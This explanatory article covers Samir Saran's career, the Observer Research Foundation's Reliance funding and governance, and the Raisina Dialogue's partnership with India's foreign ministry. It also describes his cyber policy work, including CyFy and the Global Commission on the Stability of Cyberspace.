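# Samir Saran: career, the Observer Research Foundation and the Raisina Dialogue

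## From engineering and Reliance Industries to the presidency of ORF

Samir Saran is the president of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a public policy think tank in New Delhi. He also curates the Raisina Dialogue, India's main annual conference on geopolitics and geo-economics, which ORF has held with the country's Ministry of External Affairs since 2016, and he founded CyFy, ORF's yearly conference on technology and cybersecurity. Before joining ORF, he worked for about fourteen years at Reliance Industries, the conglomerate that Dhirubhai Ambani founded. Reliance has long been ORF's largest donor.

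### Education and the Reliance years

Saran took a bachelor's degree in electrical and electronics engineering at the Manipal Institute of Technology in India, a master's in media studies at the London School of Economics, and a doctorate at the Global Sustainability Institute, part of Anglia Ruskin University in England. His official ORF biography, Observer Research Foundation's *Samir Saran*, lists these degrees without dates. Zonebourse's *Samir Saran*, an undated profile in a business database, gives 1994 for the bachelor's, 2008 for the master's and 2015 for the doctorate.

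The database is wrong about his ORF presidency, so its other dates need some support, but other evidence supports its date for the doctorate. Palgrave Macmillan published a book drawn from the thesis in 2016, and a notice of its publication, Cambridge Network's *Spotlight on ‘India’s Climate Change Identity’*, already calls him Dr Saran. In the same notice, the institute's director, Aled Jones, describes him as its first student to submit a PhD thesis. Anglia Ruskin's record of the thesis, Saran's *Discovering the 'I' in India's climate change debates* (2020), gives no year for the degree; 2020 is when the university first posted the record online. The thesis file is under permanent embargo, so readers have to turn to the book for his argument about how India sees itself in climate negotiations.

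If 2008 is the right date for the master's, Saran studied media at the end of his business career, when he already had experience handling the press. The fullest account of his Reliance years is *Samir Saran is Vice President of the Observer Research Foundation* (2017), an unsigned blog post that looks like a copy of his ORF biography from that time. According to the post, he worked in the private sector from 1994 to 2008, joined Reliance as a young engineer, and moved through its fibre and petrochemicals, power, telecom, retail and media businesses. He then took a leadership role in the chairman's office, where he managed regulatory and media affairs for the group's companies.

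The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's profile, *Samir Saran*, lists the same business lines and adds a seat on a joint government and industry panel on intellectual property and broadcasting regulation. It also dates his work with regulators and policymakers to the early 1990s, which seems early for someone who graduated in 1994. Zonebourse lists him as a vice president of Reliance for the whole period, but a new engineer would hardly have held that title, so it is presumably the last one he held.

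Of these jobs, his work in the chairman's office prepared him most for ORF. Managing a large company's relations with regulators and newspapers is fairly close to running a think tank's outreach, and much closer to it than working in petrochemicals is. The only evidence for that job is one unsigned page, and ORF's official biography of him no longer mentions Reliance.

### The newspaper behind the think tank

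The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) dates its beginning to 1990, on the eve of India's economic reforms. In its own history, ORF says India needed an independent forum to examine its problems, and takes credit for bringing leading economists and policymakers together for the first time to present an agenda for reform. This account does not mention Reliance.

*Readiness and Reliance* (2019), an investigation of ORF by the Indian magazine The Caravan, begins the story four years earlier, with a feud between Reliance and the Indian Express. In 1986 the newspaper ran a series of articles alleging that Reliance had manipulated its own share price, evaded duties and exceeded its licence for making polyester feedstock while officials looked the other way. Dhirubhai Ambani wanted a newspaper to hit back with. In late 1988 his son-in-law bought Commerce, a Bombay weekly that was short of money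 but had a useful economic research bureau. It began printing under a new name, the Observer of Business and Politics, in December 1989.

The timing was poor, because a coalition government unfriendly to Reliance had just taken office. Within months the paper's editor, Prem Shankar Jha, left to become media adviser to the new prime minister, V.P. Singh. Ambani replaced him with R.K. Mishra, whom he trusted. Mishra was editor-in-chief of the Patriot, a newspaper in which Ambani had earlier gained a controlling stake.

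Mishra and Baljit Kapoor both connect the newspaper to the think tank. A journalist who had worked under Mishra at the Patriot recalls in the blog Counterview (2024) that Mishra became chairman of ORF after the Observer paper collapsed. The same post puts Reliance's ownership of ORF at 65%, which is probably a muddled version of a funding figure, since a body with trustees has no shares to own. ORF's page of trustees lists Kapoor as a founder member. He had left the Times of India in November 1989 to become senior vice president of the Observer group of newspapers.

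When ORF was founded in 1990, India needed economists to argue about reform, and Ambani, a businessman with large interests in the outcome, already had people and a research bureau available. He was frank about those interests. Some years before the paper appeared, he told India Today that "the most important external environment is the Government of India" and that selling it ideas was what counted.

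ORF has since expanded well beyond economic reform, and it now has centres outside Delhi in Mumbai, Chennai and Kolkata. ORF Middle East's *Samir Saran* also describes affiliates in North America and the Middle East. Saran heads the Middle East affiliate as well.

### From vice president to president

Saran seems to have joined ORF in 2008. He was the vice president in charge of outreach and business development when the Skoll Foundation's *Samir Saran* appeared, and Lawfare's *Samir Saran* also lists him as a senior fellow. Business development at a think tank means finding money and partners, so the post drew more on his work at Reliance than on his research.

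It is unclear exactly when Saran became president. Zonebourse dates his presidency from 2008, but ORF's conference publications rule this out. Observer Research Foundation's *The New Normal* (2017), a report on the January 2017 Raisina Dialogue, lists Sunjoy Joshi as director and Saran as vice president. Observer Research Foundation's *Managing Disruptive Transitions* (2018), the booklet for the following January's conference, lists Joshi as chairman and Saran still as vice president, including for the session he moderated with the prime ministers of India and Israel. There was also no obvious vacancy in 2008 or soon after, since Joshi had headed the institute as director since 2009, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Sunjoy Joshi*. The Zonebourse entry most likely combines the year Saran joined ORF with his present title.

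The latest possible date for Saran's promotion is less certain. The Caravan's *Parent Entity* (2020), a follow-up to the magazine's investigation, calls him ORF's president when describing the January 2020 launch of a book he co-wrote. The article was published on the last day of that year, so it may have used a title he did not yet hold at the launch. But *Samir Saran*, an undated profile from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also calls him president, and the newest work it cites is from 2018. If he had been promoted only in 2020, the profile would probably have mentioned the new book. No dated announcement has been found. Saran became president after mid-January 2018, and probably before the end of 2019.

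Joshi's title changed first, and the two men have led the institute together since. Joshi is a former civil servant who joined the Indian Administrative Service in 1983 and handled oil and gas exploration as a joint secretary in the petroleum ministry before he retired early in 2009. ORF describes only the president's duties. Saran sits on the board and gives "strategic direction and leadership" to ORF's centres on fundraising, research projects, the design of its conferences and other platforms, and outreach. Joshi's entry on the trustees' page covers his career but lists no duties.

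Their roles at the Raisina Dialogue suggest how they divided the rest of the work. In 2017 Joshi made the opening remarks before Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke, and Saran gave the vote of thanks. In 2018 Joshi signed the institution's welcome message, while Saran, as curator, wrote the essay setting out the theme. This division is common, with the chairman presiding over the board and representing the institute on formal occasions while the president runs it. Saran had raised funds as vice president and continued to do so.

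### Who pays for ORF

Most of the money that the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) raises inside India comes from Reliance Industries, Saran's former employer. ORF has published its domestic contributions by quarter, with names and amounts, for April 2016 to March 2025. In the year to March 2017, the quarterly entries add up to Rs 27.69 crore (one crore is 10 million), of which Reliance gave Rs 21.34 crore, or 77%. In the year to March 2025, Reliance gave Rs 22.5 crore of the Rs 36.98 crore total, or 61%.

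Reliance's share fluctuated between those two years rather than declining steadily. It was 74% in 2017–18, then 84%, then 93% in 2019–20. It stayed above 80% for two more years and dropped to 55% in 2023–24 before rising again. The latest figure is as low as 61% largely because Aramco Asia India, an arm of the Saudi state oil company, gave Rs 8.5 crore, nearly a quarter of the total. Without Aramco, Reliance's share would have been 79%, slightly more than in 2016–17.

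The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) reports foreign funding in a separate list, which runs a year longer than the domestic one, to March 2026. ORF has also changed how it classifies some donors. Facebook's Indian subsidiary is listed as domestic up to early 2018, foreign from 2019 to 2022, and domestic again in 2024. Reliance's share of the domestic list therefore looks higher in the middle years than it would have if ORF had kept counting such companies as Indian. Combining the two lists removes this distortion.

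| Year (April to March) | Reliance, Rs crore | All domestic donors, Rs crore | All foreign donors, Rs crore | Reliance's share of domestic | Reliance's share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 15.1 | 85% | 38% |
| 2021–22 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 17.8 | 86% | 42% |
| 2022–23 | 17.0 | 23.4 | 34.2 | 73% | 30% |
| 2023–24 | 17.0 | 31.1 | 23.0 | 55% | 31% |
| 2024–25 | 22.5 | 37.0 | 18.5 | 61% | 41% |

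(The first Reliance figure includes Rs 1.25 crore from Reliance Ventures.) On this wider measure, Reliance supplies between 30% and 40% of ORF's funding, with no clear trend over the five years. That share is much smaller than the domestic list alone suggests, but still larger than any other donor's. The next-largest donor is now the Gates Foundation, which gave about Rs 19 crore of the Rs 29.5 crore that ORF received from abroad in 2025–26, nearly as much as Reliance had given the year before.

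ORF's figures can be checked against at least one foreign donor's records. The American MacArthur Foundation's grants page, *Observer Research Foundation*, lists $500,000 over two years from 2024 and another $50,000 in 2026 for work on artificial intelligence and inclusion. ORF recorded payments from MacArthur of about Rs 2.1 crore in September 2024, Rs 2.2 crore in August 2025 and Rs 45 lakh in February 2026, which is roughly the rupee value of those grants.

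The kind of funding matters at least as much as the share. ORF labels each domestic contribution either as project funding, which pays for a particular piece of work, or as "core funding and general grant", which an institute can spend on salaries, rent or whatever it chooses. Nearly all the domestic donors, including the Ministry of External Affairs, fund projects. In the year to March 2025, all domestic core funding came from Reliance. Over the nine years, the only other core donors on the list were Reliance Ventures, the mortgage lender Dewan Housing and Coca-Cola, and none of them kept giving core funding. A think tank that loses a project donor can drop the project, but one that loses its main core donor still has to cover its running costs, as ORF's managers must know.

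Summing up The Caravan's 2019 investigation at the end of 2020, its reporter wrote that ORF avows its independence but remains deeply tied to Reliance "both financially and operationally". The donor lists support the financial claim, and the makeup of the board is evidence for the operational one. Of the eight trustees on ORF's page, Jagannatha Kumar, the honorary treasurer, is chief executive of the Reliance Foundation, and B. Srinivasan is chief of staff in the chairman's office at Reliance Industries, where he also heads corporate communications. Saran once worked in the chairman's office too. ORF's American affiliate, ORF America, has a similar link to Reliance. The three voting members of its *Board of Directors* are Joshi, Saran and Mathew Oommen, the president of Reliance's telecom company, Jio.

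In its mandate, however, ORF promises "non-partisan, independent, well-researched analyses" to governments, business and civil society. The promise could be sincere even if the ties are real. Donors and trustees with a stake in policy may leave researchers alone, but they can also shape research without giving instructions, when an institute's staff choose not to study certain subjects. The Caravan argues persuasively that a company whose fortunes depend on government decisions has good reason to fund an institute that ministers like. But showing that Reliance influenced ORF's research would require comparing what ORF has published on telecom, retail and energy with what Reliance wanted from the government at the time.

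## How the Raisina Dialogue is run with the foreign ministry

The Raisina Dialogue grew out of a 2015 decision by the Ministry of External Affairs (MEA) to widen the job of its policy planning division. The division had mainly produced analysis, position papers and draft speeches, but was now also to help create conferences in India that leaders from around the world would attend. The Lok Sabha Committee on External Affairs' *India's Policy Planning and Role of Think Tanks* (2023) includes the reasons the ministry gave the committee. The ministry wanted more attention for Indian foreign policy, new ideas from outside government, and informal occasions for Indian leaders to meet visiting dignitaries.

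Both the ministry and the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) have taken credit for the idea. In ORF's *Conference Booklet 2017* (2017), S. Jaishankar described the Dialogue as part of the ministry's efforts to encourage a platform for debate on geopolitics. Jaishankar, now the foreign minister, was then foreign secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant. Later in the booklet, Sunjoy Joshi, then ORF's director, called the Dialogue a joint initiative, but also wrote that ORF had conceived it as a forum that went beyond national boundaries.

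The first Raisina Dialogue took place in March 2016, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the second in January 2017. Vinay Kwatra, a later foreign secretary, told the committee that the series began in 2015 and that Modi spoke in 2016, but the booklet shows that both dates are a year too early. The format resembles a Track 1.5 dialogue, in which officials and non-officials from different countries talk without formally negotiating.

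### What each partner supplies

ORF does most of the organising. In 2017 the organising team had seven members, five from ORF and two from the foreign ministry's policy planning division. Observer Research Foundation's *Conference Booklet* (2025) also lists seven people across the management and curatorial teams, only one of them from the ministry. Nearly 60 other people helped with that edition, all of them ORF staff, interns or volunteers. ORF also deals with the press and streams the public sessions on its own channels.

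The ministry's main contribution is access to the Indian government. Kwatra told the Lok Sabha Committee on External Affairs that the ministry works with ORF because ORF invites political leaders to its conferences. When a foreign leader accepts, the government has to find time for meetings. He gave the example of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, whose visit for the 2022 edition committed India's leaders to seeing her. A visiting foreign minister likewise expects to see Jaishankar, so officials have to check his diary before they agree. ORF could hardly offer these meetings alone, and they must make the trip to Delhi much easier for a minister to justify.

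The ministry also hosted the opening dinner in 2017, and the foreign secretary gave a separate dinner for invited guests. In 2025 the foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, made the welcome remarks.

The ministry's influence on the content is harder to measure. Kwatra said conference organisers sometimes ask the ministry for its views on a theme, and sometimes accept them. He also said the policy planning division works with the organisers of the Dialogue and similar events to make sure the events convey India's point of view. The messages in the 2017 booklet loosely fit his account. Sushma Swaraj, then foreign minister, credited "the organisers" with choosing the theme, while Jaishankar wrote that "we" had chosen it.

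According to The Caravan, ORF bore a large share of the cost as well as the organising, and the ministry added official standing and some money. Corporate sponsors also pay for part of it. Kwatra recalled that the Dialogue once had to look for sponsors, and said that sponsors now fight each other to take part. A sponsor might get something like the invitation-only "ORF-Moody's Dinner Conversation" on India's infrastructure, which was part of the 2017 programme. Observer Research Foundation's *Domestic contributions received between January to March 2025*, which also covers earlier years, lists Rs 10 lakh (1 million rupees) in project funding from the Indian arm of Moody's, the credit rating company, in the same quarter as the dinner. Neither ORF's donor lists nor the ministry's grant tables give a total budget for the conference, so the exact split is unknown.

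### Saran and the other organisers

In 2017 Saran was one of five hosts and did not yet have a separate title. The others were Jaishankar and Santosh Jha from the ministry, and Joshi and Ashok Malik from ORF. Malik, a distinguished fellow who ran ORF's research on India's neighbourhood, was nearly Saran's equal at the event. He and Saran wrote the introduction, which described the Dialogue as designed and curated in India but not belonging exclusively to it.

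The three ORF hosts also ran sessions. Malik called the conference to order and moderated the first panel, which included the former Afghan president Hamid Karzai and the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd. Saran moderated the speeches by Jaishankar, the French president's diplomatic adviser and Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary. Joshi interviewed India's energy minister and moderated an address by Stephen Harper, the former prime minister of Canada.

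By 2025 Saran alone was the curator, a title he already held in 2018. The 2025 booklet lists him separately from the four hosts, Joshi, Misri, ORF vice president Harsh V. Pant and a joint secretary from the ministry. Malik had moved to The Asia Group, a consultancy, but came back to moderate a dinner with the commerce minister.

Saran's most visible task as curator is to explain the theme. In his note for 2025, he linked that year's theme, Kālachakra (the wheel of time), to the earlier ones, starting with connectivity in Asia in 2016. He also complained in the note that far more people ask to speak than want to listen. He moderated that year's opening panel, which included Britain's national security adviser and Slovenia's deputy prime minister.

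The booklets do not record who chooses the speakers. Saran presumably has a lot of influence over the choice, because his duties as president of ORF include fundraising and designing its conferences. But other people manage the event from day to day, so his role is probably more editorial than managerial.

Saran may have a third role. According to ORF Middle East's biography of him, he founded and heads RPIF, which runs the Dialogue and related events. The biography does not give RPIF's full name, although the R presumably stands for Raisina. It also does not state when he founded RPIF or whether it is a company, a trust or a society, and no other public record of it has turned up. Everyone on the 2025 staff list belongs to either ORF or the ministry.

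If RPIF does administer the Dialogue and is legally separate from ORF, it could sign contracts and take sponsors' money in its own name, and ORF's donor lists might not show those payments. It could also give Saran a formal position at the Dialogue that did not depend on his job at ORF. Confirming either possibility would require a registration record or accounts.

### Growth in Delhi and abroad

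More than 120 delegates from 40 countries came to the first edition, and over 250 from 65 countries came to the second. The seventh, in April 2022, had 14 foreign ministers and participants from more than 90 countries, according to Dhruva Jaishankar's *Introducing ORF America and the Raisina Dialogue DC* (2022). Jaishankar heads ORF's American affiliate and is the foreign minister's son. For 2023, the Observer Research Foundation expected people from about 100 countries, according to its *Conference Booklet* (2023), and the Ministry of External Affairs (2023) expected more than 2,500 to attend in person. Kwatra counted at least 30 foreign ministers that year. In 2025 Saran put attendance at nearly 4,000.

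These totals somewhat overstate the growth. Saran and Malik described the 250 people in 2017 as international participants and speakers, which seems to leave out most of the Indians who attended, while Saran's figure for 2025 covers all "stakeholders". The number of countries is a fairer measure, and it more than doubled between 2016 and 2023.

Kwatra thought that Modi's first appearance had changed how people saw the Dialogue. By Saran's count in 2025, Modi had attended every year since 2017 but spoken only once. A foreign guest usually gives the main speech at the opening. Italy's prime minister was the guest in 2023, and the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, was the guest in 2024, according to the High Commission of India, Canberra's *Raisina Dialogue 2024*.

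The 11th edition ran from 5 to 7 March 2026. Modi opened it, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, gave the keynote. The ministry said 110 countries were represented, but Acton (2026) reported more than 130 in *Raisina Dialogue 2026 Opens in New Delhi*. Neither explained how they counted. Saran told the audience that he had spent the previous five days as a travel agent, because the war in Iran had forced many guests to change their flights.

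Stubb's speech is a good example of what the ministry hopes to gain. He said that India should have a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council, and proposed that world leaders meet in India to discuss the international order after the wars in Ukraine and Iran. The audience applauded when he quoted Jaishankar's well-known complaint that Europe treats its own problems as the world's. Such statements carry more weight coming from a European head of state at a conference in Delhi than they would in an Indian press release. Jaishankar gave the vote of thanks, which Saran had given in 2017.

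The Dialogue has also produced smaller events abroad. ORF America held its first in-person Raisina Dialogue DC in Washington on 26 April 2022, during that year's Delhi conference, partly for people who could not or would not make the long trip. By 2025 there were forums in the United States, Australia, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, and Saran announced a Mediterranean edition in Marseille. Acton reported that in 2026 Saran described meetings in Australia, Japan, the Emirates and Marseille, and said that Raisina Americas would start in Canada that year. This list does not include the American event. Raisina Americas may be replacing it, or Saran may have left it out.

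Other programmes bring people to India early in their careers. The first group of Raisina Young Fellows, in 2017, had 39 members from 26 countries, all under 35. ORF and the ministry also run a forum for young diplomats. Its first session, in 2022, brought 30 diplomats to Delhi and other parts of India for ten days. Kwatra said many of the diplomats the forum brings in have never visited the country before. These programmes are a cheap, long-term investment for the ministry, because some participants will eventually run their countries' foreign policy.

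### The ministry's grants

The ministry's direct spending on the Dialogue has been modest. An annexe to its parliamentary answer *Financial Assistance to the Universities/Institutions for conducting research* lists the sums for five years, as well as what the ministry gave the India Foundation, another Delhi think tank, for the Indian Ocean Conference.

| Year (April to March) | ORF, Raisina Dialogue (Rs lakh) | India Foundation, Indian Ocean Conference (Rs lakh) | All seminars and studies (Rs lakh) |
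|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 580.7 |
| 2017–18 | 99.6 | 100.8 | 413.1 |
| 2018–19 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 464.5 |
| 2019–20 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 484.4 |
| 2020–21 | none listed | none listed | 143.1 |

Over the first four years the ministry gave ORF Rs 3.79 crore for its conference, about the same as the Rs 3.77 crore it gave the India Foundation, whose directors in 2017 included Ram Madhav, then a national general secretary of the ruling party. The ministry seems to have had a standard rate of about Rs 1 crore for a flagship event. ORF also received other grants, including Rs 58 lakh in each of 2017–18 and 2018–19 for research on the BRICS group of countries. All these grants were small compared with the support from Reliance.

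The blank for 2020–21 probably reflects the pandemic. The New Indian Express' *Seminars get major chunk of MEA research grants* attributes a sharp fall in the ministry's conference spending that year largely to the pandemic. But ORF's donor list shows that the ministry paid the foundation Rs 84.7 lakh between October and December 2020, and the parliamentary committee's report lists the Dialogue among the events the ministry supported in 2020–21.

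Tax and a late payment would explain the difference. ORF seems to record the ministry's money after deducting India's 18% goods and services tax. For example, the 2018–19 grant of Rs 99.18 lakh appears on ORF's list as Rs 84.05 lakh, which is the same sum without the tax. A grant of Rs 1 crore would likewise appear as Rs 84.7 lakh. ORF recorded nothing from the ministry in 2019–20, so the payment in late 2020 was most likely that year's grant, paid several months after the event.

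Figures for later years come only from ORF's list, which does not show what each payment was for. ORF recorded no money from the ministry in 2021–22 and two payments in 2022–23, of Rs 83.8 lakh and Rs 86.0 lakh. Each comes to about Rs 1 crore with tax added. Two editions of the Dialogue fell in that financial year, in April 2022 and March 2023, so the ministry's payment per edition had probably not changed.

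Payments then rose to Rs 5.2 crore in 2023–24 and fell back to Rs 1.55 crore in 2024–25. The Dialogue probably does not account for the whole rise, because India held the presidency of the G20 group of large economies until the end of November 2023, and the ministry was working with think tanks on many related events. Without a breakdown by project, nobody outside ORF and the ministry can say how much went to Raisina.

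### The conflict-of-interest criticism

In December 2020, The Caravan criticised the arrangement because Reliance, a company with every reason to seek the government's favour, was heavily subsidising a diplomatic event through ORF, and people rarely mentioned this. It also objected that the foreign minister's son worked for ORF, which his father's ministry had chosen as a partner.

The donor lists leave little doubt that Reliance has given money, but it is much less clear what the company gets from the Dialogue. Two of its executives were among the featured delegates in 2017, and an adviser to the Reliance Foundation sat on a panel about development aid in 2025, which is not much at a conference of this size. If the company benefits, it is more likely through the goodwill of ministers who enjoy a more lavish event than their own ministry could have staged, and a conference programme would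 not show that.

The second complaint depends on the order of events. In 2017, when S. Jaishankar was foreign secretary, his son Dhruva worked at Brookings India, another think tank. The Caravan's reporter, then writing for a different publication, asked Dhruva about conflicts of interest. He answered that he kept "a firewall between my professional and personal lives", and pointed out that his father had never spoken at Brookings India. S. Jaishankar became foreign minister in May 2019, and that September his son joined ORF to direct its new American initiative, a post that The Pioneer's *ORF too got China fund* also reported. In January 2020 father and son spoke at the Raisina Dialogue, and at an ORF event the minister launched a book by Saran and a co-author. In September 2020, ORF hosted an online discussion between the minister and Saran about the minister's own book.

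By the son's own standard, then, the firewall had gone. But the appointment cannot explain why the ministry chose ORF, because the partnership was already more than three years old. The grant for the Dialogue also rose by no more than a few thousand rupees a month in the year he joined. The conflict of interest is that the minister's department now funds and lends its name to an ORF event while his son holds a senior post at ORF's American affiliate. The minister has since also edited the Dialogue's anniversary volume, *Raisina Chronicles* (2024), with Saran. This would be a problem even if neither Jaishankar had ever done the other a favour, because outsiders cannot check.

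The Caravan's article includes no response to these criticisms from ORF, Saran or either Jaishankar, except the son's 2017 answer about his previous employer. No later reply from any of them is known.

The closest thing to an official defence is Kwatra's evidence to the Lok Sabha Committee on External Affairs in 2022 and 2023. Members asked how an independent think tank's Dialogue related to the government. Kwatra said that ORF was independent and worked with the government because it invited political leaders. He argued that other countries were all trying to build such events, and mentioned the Munich Security Conference and Singapore's Shangri-La Dialogue. He thought India needed several of its own. When members asked how think tanks' work had helped the ministry make policy, he admitted that he had no statistical evidence. He said that the value of a conference like Raisina was zero by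 one measure and beyond comparison by another.

Kwatra also told the committee that speakers at the Dialogue criticise Indian foreign policy. His example was weak, because he described it as a session on global transitions that had nothing to do with the government's position. The 2017 programme is better evidence of openness. It had speakers from Iran, Russia, China and the American military, and Shashi Tharoor, an opposition member of parliament, moderated one of the main panels. Saran and Malik promised that year that the Dialogue would not be propaganda or a one-sided message, but Kwatra said that the ministry had deliberately set out to make it "the global benchmark to reflect Indian thinking". Raisina seems to give critics a platform while still serving the government that backs it.

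In its recommendations, the committee praised the Dialogue in almost the same words Kwatra had used and urged the ministry to build more platforms like it. When a member of the upper house asked in December 2024 about plans to do so, a junior minister replied that some existing conferences were already among the world's leading ones (Ministry of External Affairs, *Strategies for Strengthening India's Foreign Policy*, 2024).

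In its written evidence to the committee, the ministry also said that think tanks should be open about where their money comes from, to stay credible and avoid conflicts of interest. ORF largely does this by publishing its donors' names and the amounts they give, but there is no such public list for RPIF.

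## Cyber policy work, commissions and boards

Saran was running CyFy, ORF's international technology conference, more than two years before the first Raisina Dialogue. CyFy first took place in New Delhi on 14 and 15 October 2013, according to The Security Times' *Finding a middle way* (2013). ORF organised it with the Federation of Indian Chambers of Commerce and Industry (FICCI), a business association. Index on Censorship reported in *India challenges cyber governance and security* that the government's National Security Council Secretariat supported the event.

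ORF's biographies call Saran the founder of CyFy, but the programme for the first edition, in 2013, lists him as co-chair with Virat Bhatia, who headed FICCI's committee on communications and the digital economy. By 2017 Saran was the chair, and Bhatia was not among his three co-chairs.

The programme for the first CyFy listed India's deputy national security adviser as the closing speaker. One session, on how governments and citizens should talk to each other, was subtitled "Avoiding the PRISM paradigm", after the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden had exposed that June. American officials did not attend. The arrangement resembled ORF's later one with the foreign ministry for Raisina, but CyFy was much smaller. The 2014 edition had just over 55 speakers from 12 countries and 350 attendees, according to Digital Watch's *Cyfy 2015* (2015).

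### The India-US cyber dialogue

In September 2015, Indian and American ministers met in Washington for the first Strategic and Commercial Dialogue between the two countries and backed a Track 1.5 dialogue on cyber issues. According to ORF, the two governments agreed to establish it. The Internet Democracy Project's *Cybersecurity and bilateral ties of India and the United States* says they welcomed a decision to convene it, which leaves open whose idea it was.

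ORF and the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, hosted the first meeting in Washington on 10 and 11 May 2016. Gulshan Rai, India's national cyber security coordinator, chaired the dialogue, and Saran co-convened it with Adam Segal of the Council. Participants discussed start-ups, internet-connected devices and data protection for businesses. The conveners planned to publish a two-year road map with recommendations for both governments. ORF's notice of the meeting includes these plans but no results, so it is better evidence of Saran's access to officials than of any effect on policy.

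It is unclear how long this dialogue lasted, but ORF and its affiliate ORF America have since held similar talks. ORF America started a Track 1.5 dialogue on technology cooperation with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. Saran gave the welcome remarks, and one of the next speakers was Mathew Oommen, the Reliance executive who sits with him on ORF America's board. ORF worked with the Council on Foreign Relations again on a roundtable about technology and supply chains on 4 March 2026, the day before that year's Raisina Dialogue opened. In its announcement, ORF acknowledged that recent events had raised questions about the stability of relations between India and the United States.

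### The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace was an independent body that proposed rules of behaviour for governments, companies and others online. It started in February 2017 at the Munich Security Conference and had 28 members from 16 countries, including former officials, engineers and academics. Saran was one of two Indian members. The other, former deputy national security adviser Latha Reddy, co-chaired the Commission with Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security.

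The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, brought together the Commission's first supporters, and the original funders were the Dutch foreign ministry, Microsoft and the Internet Society. Two descriptions of the Commission are therefore partly right. Joseph Nye, an American political scientist on the Commission, wrote in The Strategist's *Eight norms for stability in cyberspace* (2019) that the Dutch government had convened it. The co-chairs called it a civil society initiative in the final report, *Advancing Cyberstability* (2019).

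The Commission's main product was a set of eight norms, which set out shared expectations about behaviour but are not legally binding. It addressed them to companies and individuals as well as states because private firms build and run most of cyberspace and are often the first to respond to attacks.

Half of the norms call for restraint by both states and non-state actors. Neither should damage the "public core" of the internet, the basic systems that every connection depends on, such as the one that matches website names to machines. Nor should they disrupt the technical systems behind elections and referendums, tamper with products during development and production, or take over the public's devices to build botnets, which are networks of machines that an attacker controls remotely.

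The norm on the public core covers only intentional and substantial damage, and the norm on tampering covers only tampering that could substantially harm the stability of cyberspace. An intelligence agency that secretly altered a few devices for spying could argue that it had broken neither.

Two other norms apply only to states. A government that discovers an unknown flaw in widely used software can warn the maker or keep the flaw secret and exploit it. The Commission wanted governments to decide through a transparent procedure, with disclosure as the default. It also wanted them to pass laws and take other measures to ensure basic "cyber hygiene", the routine precautions that stop or limit familiar kinds of attack.

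The Commission proposed that makers of important products should put security and stability first, take reasonable steps to avoid serious flaws, and fix any that appear later quickly and openly. In its last norm, it opposed "hacking back". Some companies wanted the right to attack across borders in self-defence because states could not always protect them. The Commission thought this would harm third parties and escalate conflicts, so it said only states should carry out offensive operations and that they should prevent private ones.

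The norm on the public core has had the clearest effect. The Commission called for the core's protection at the end of a meeting in New Delhi on 20 and 21 November 2017. According to the Commission's news pages, the European Union included a commitment to protect it in its 2019 Cybersecurity Act.

No known source connects Saran to this outcome or to any single norm. The Commission issued its norms collectively. In the weeks after the final report, the Commission's news pages linked to articles by Nye and several other members, but none by Saran.

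ORF researchers Arun Mohan Sukumar, Madhulika Srikumar and Bedavyasa Mohanty wrote one of the papers that the Commission ordered for its first collection of research in November 2017. The Commission also thanked Sukumar and another ORF researcher, Akhil Deo, for work that guided its discussions.

The Commission also reached an audience in Delhi through CyFy. ORF's *CyFy 2017 agenda* (2017) lists Reddy and Saran in the opening session on 3 October, seven weeks before the Commission met in the city. Sean Kanuck, a CyFy co-chair that year, also helped lead the Commission's research advisory group.

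The Commission completed its mandate with its final report in November 2019. Its secretariat published one more series of papers in December 2021 and then closed, according to The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. Saran is therefore no longer a commissioner, although some profiles still describe him as one.

### Governing boards, advisory councils and consulting

Saran's other posts differ widely in responsibility. Members of a governing board share legal responsibility for an institution, while members of an advisory council only offer views, which the host can ignore. An adviser to a consultancy serves the firm and its clients.

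| Body | Saran's post | Kind of post | Dates and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| East-West Center | Member, Board of Governors | Governing | From October 2023; first term due to end about October 2026, renewal not known |
| ORF America | Member, Board of Directors | Governing, at an ORF affiliate | Current; start date not known |
| World Economic Forum, council on cybersecurity | Member | Advisory | Past; dates not known |
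| World Economic Forum, council on geopolitics | Co-chair | Advisory | Current; on the council by April 2025 |
| World Economic Forum, Global Risks Advisory Board | Member | Advisory | Current in mid-2026; start date not known |
| Microsoft's Digital Peace Now | Board member | Unclear | On ORF's biography in April 2025, gone by June 2026 |
| The Asia Group | Senior adviser | Advice to a private firm | Profile still online in November 2026; dates not known |

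The East-West Center is the only institution outside the ORF group that Saran is known to have helped govern. The US Congress set it up in 1960 to improve relations among the United States, Asia and the Pacific islands through study, training and research (Lokmat Times, *ORF President Samir Saran to join East-West Center's Board of Governors*, 2023). It is based in Honolulu and has no connection with the EastWest Institute, which helped run the cyber commission's secretariat.

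The East-West Center (2023) announced on 10 July 2023 that its board had elected Saran to one of the five international seats. The board has 18 members. The governor of Hawaii and the US secretary of state appoint five each, and those ten elect the five international members, who come from Asia and the Pacific. The other three, including the governor, sit on the board because of the offices they hold.

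According to an older guide by the Hawaii Legislative Reference Bureau, the board runs the Center, and members serve three-year terms, with no more than three terms each. ORF still listed Saran as a member in June 2026. If the rules have not changed, his first term ended around October, and there has been no public notice of a second. No known account links him to a particular board decision.

ORF America's board is less of an outside post, since Sunjoy Joshi chairs both it and ORF. Two of the four members of the affiliate's separate advisory council worked on the cyber commission. Jane Holl Lute, a former deputy secretary of homeland security, was a commissioner, and Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, was one of its special representatives and advisers. Saran may have recruited them to the council, but both were already well known in the field and could have joined in other ways.

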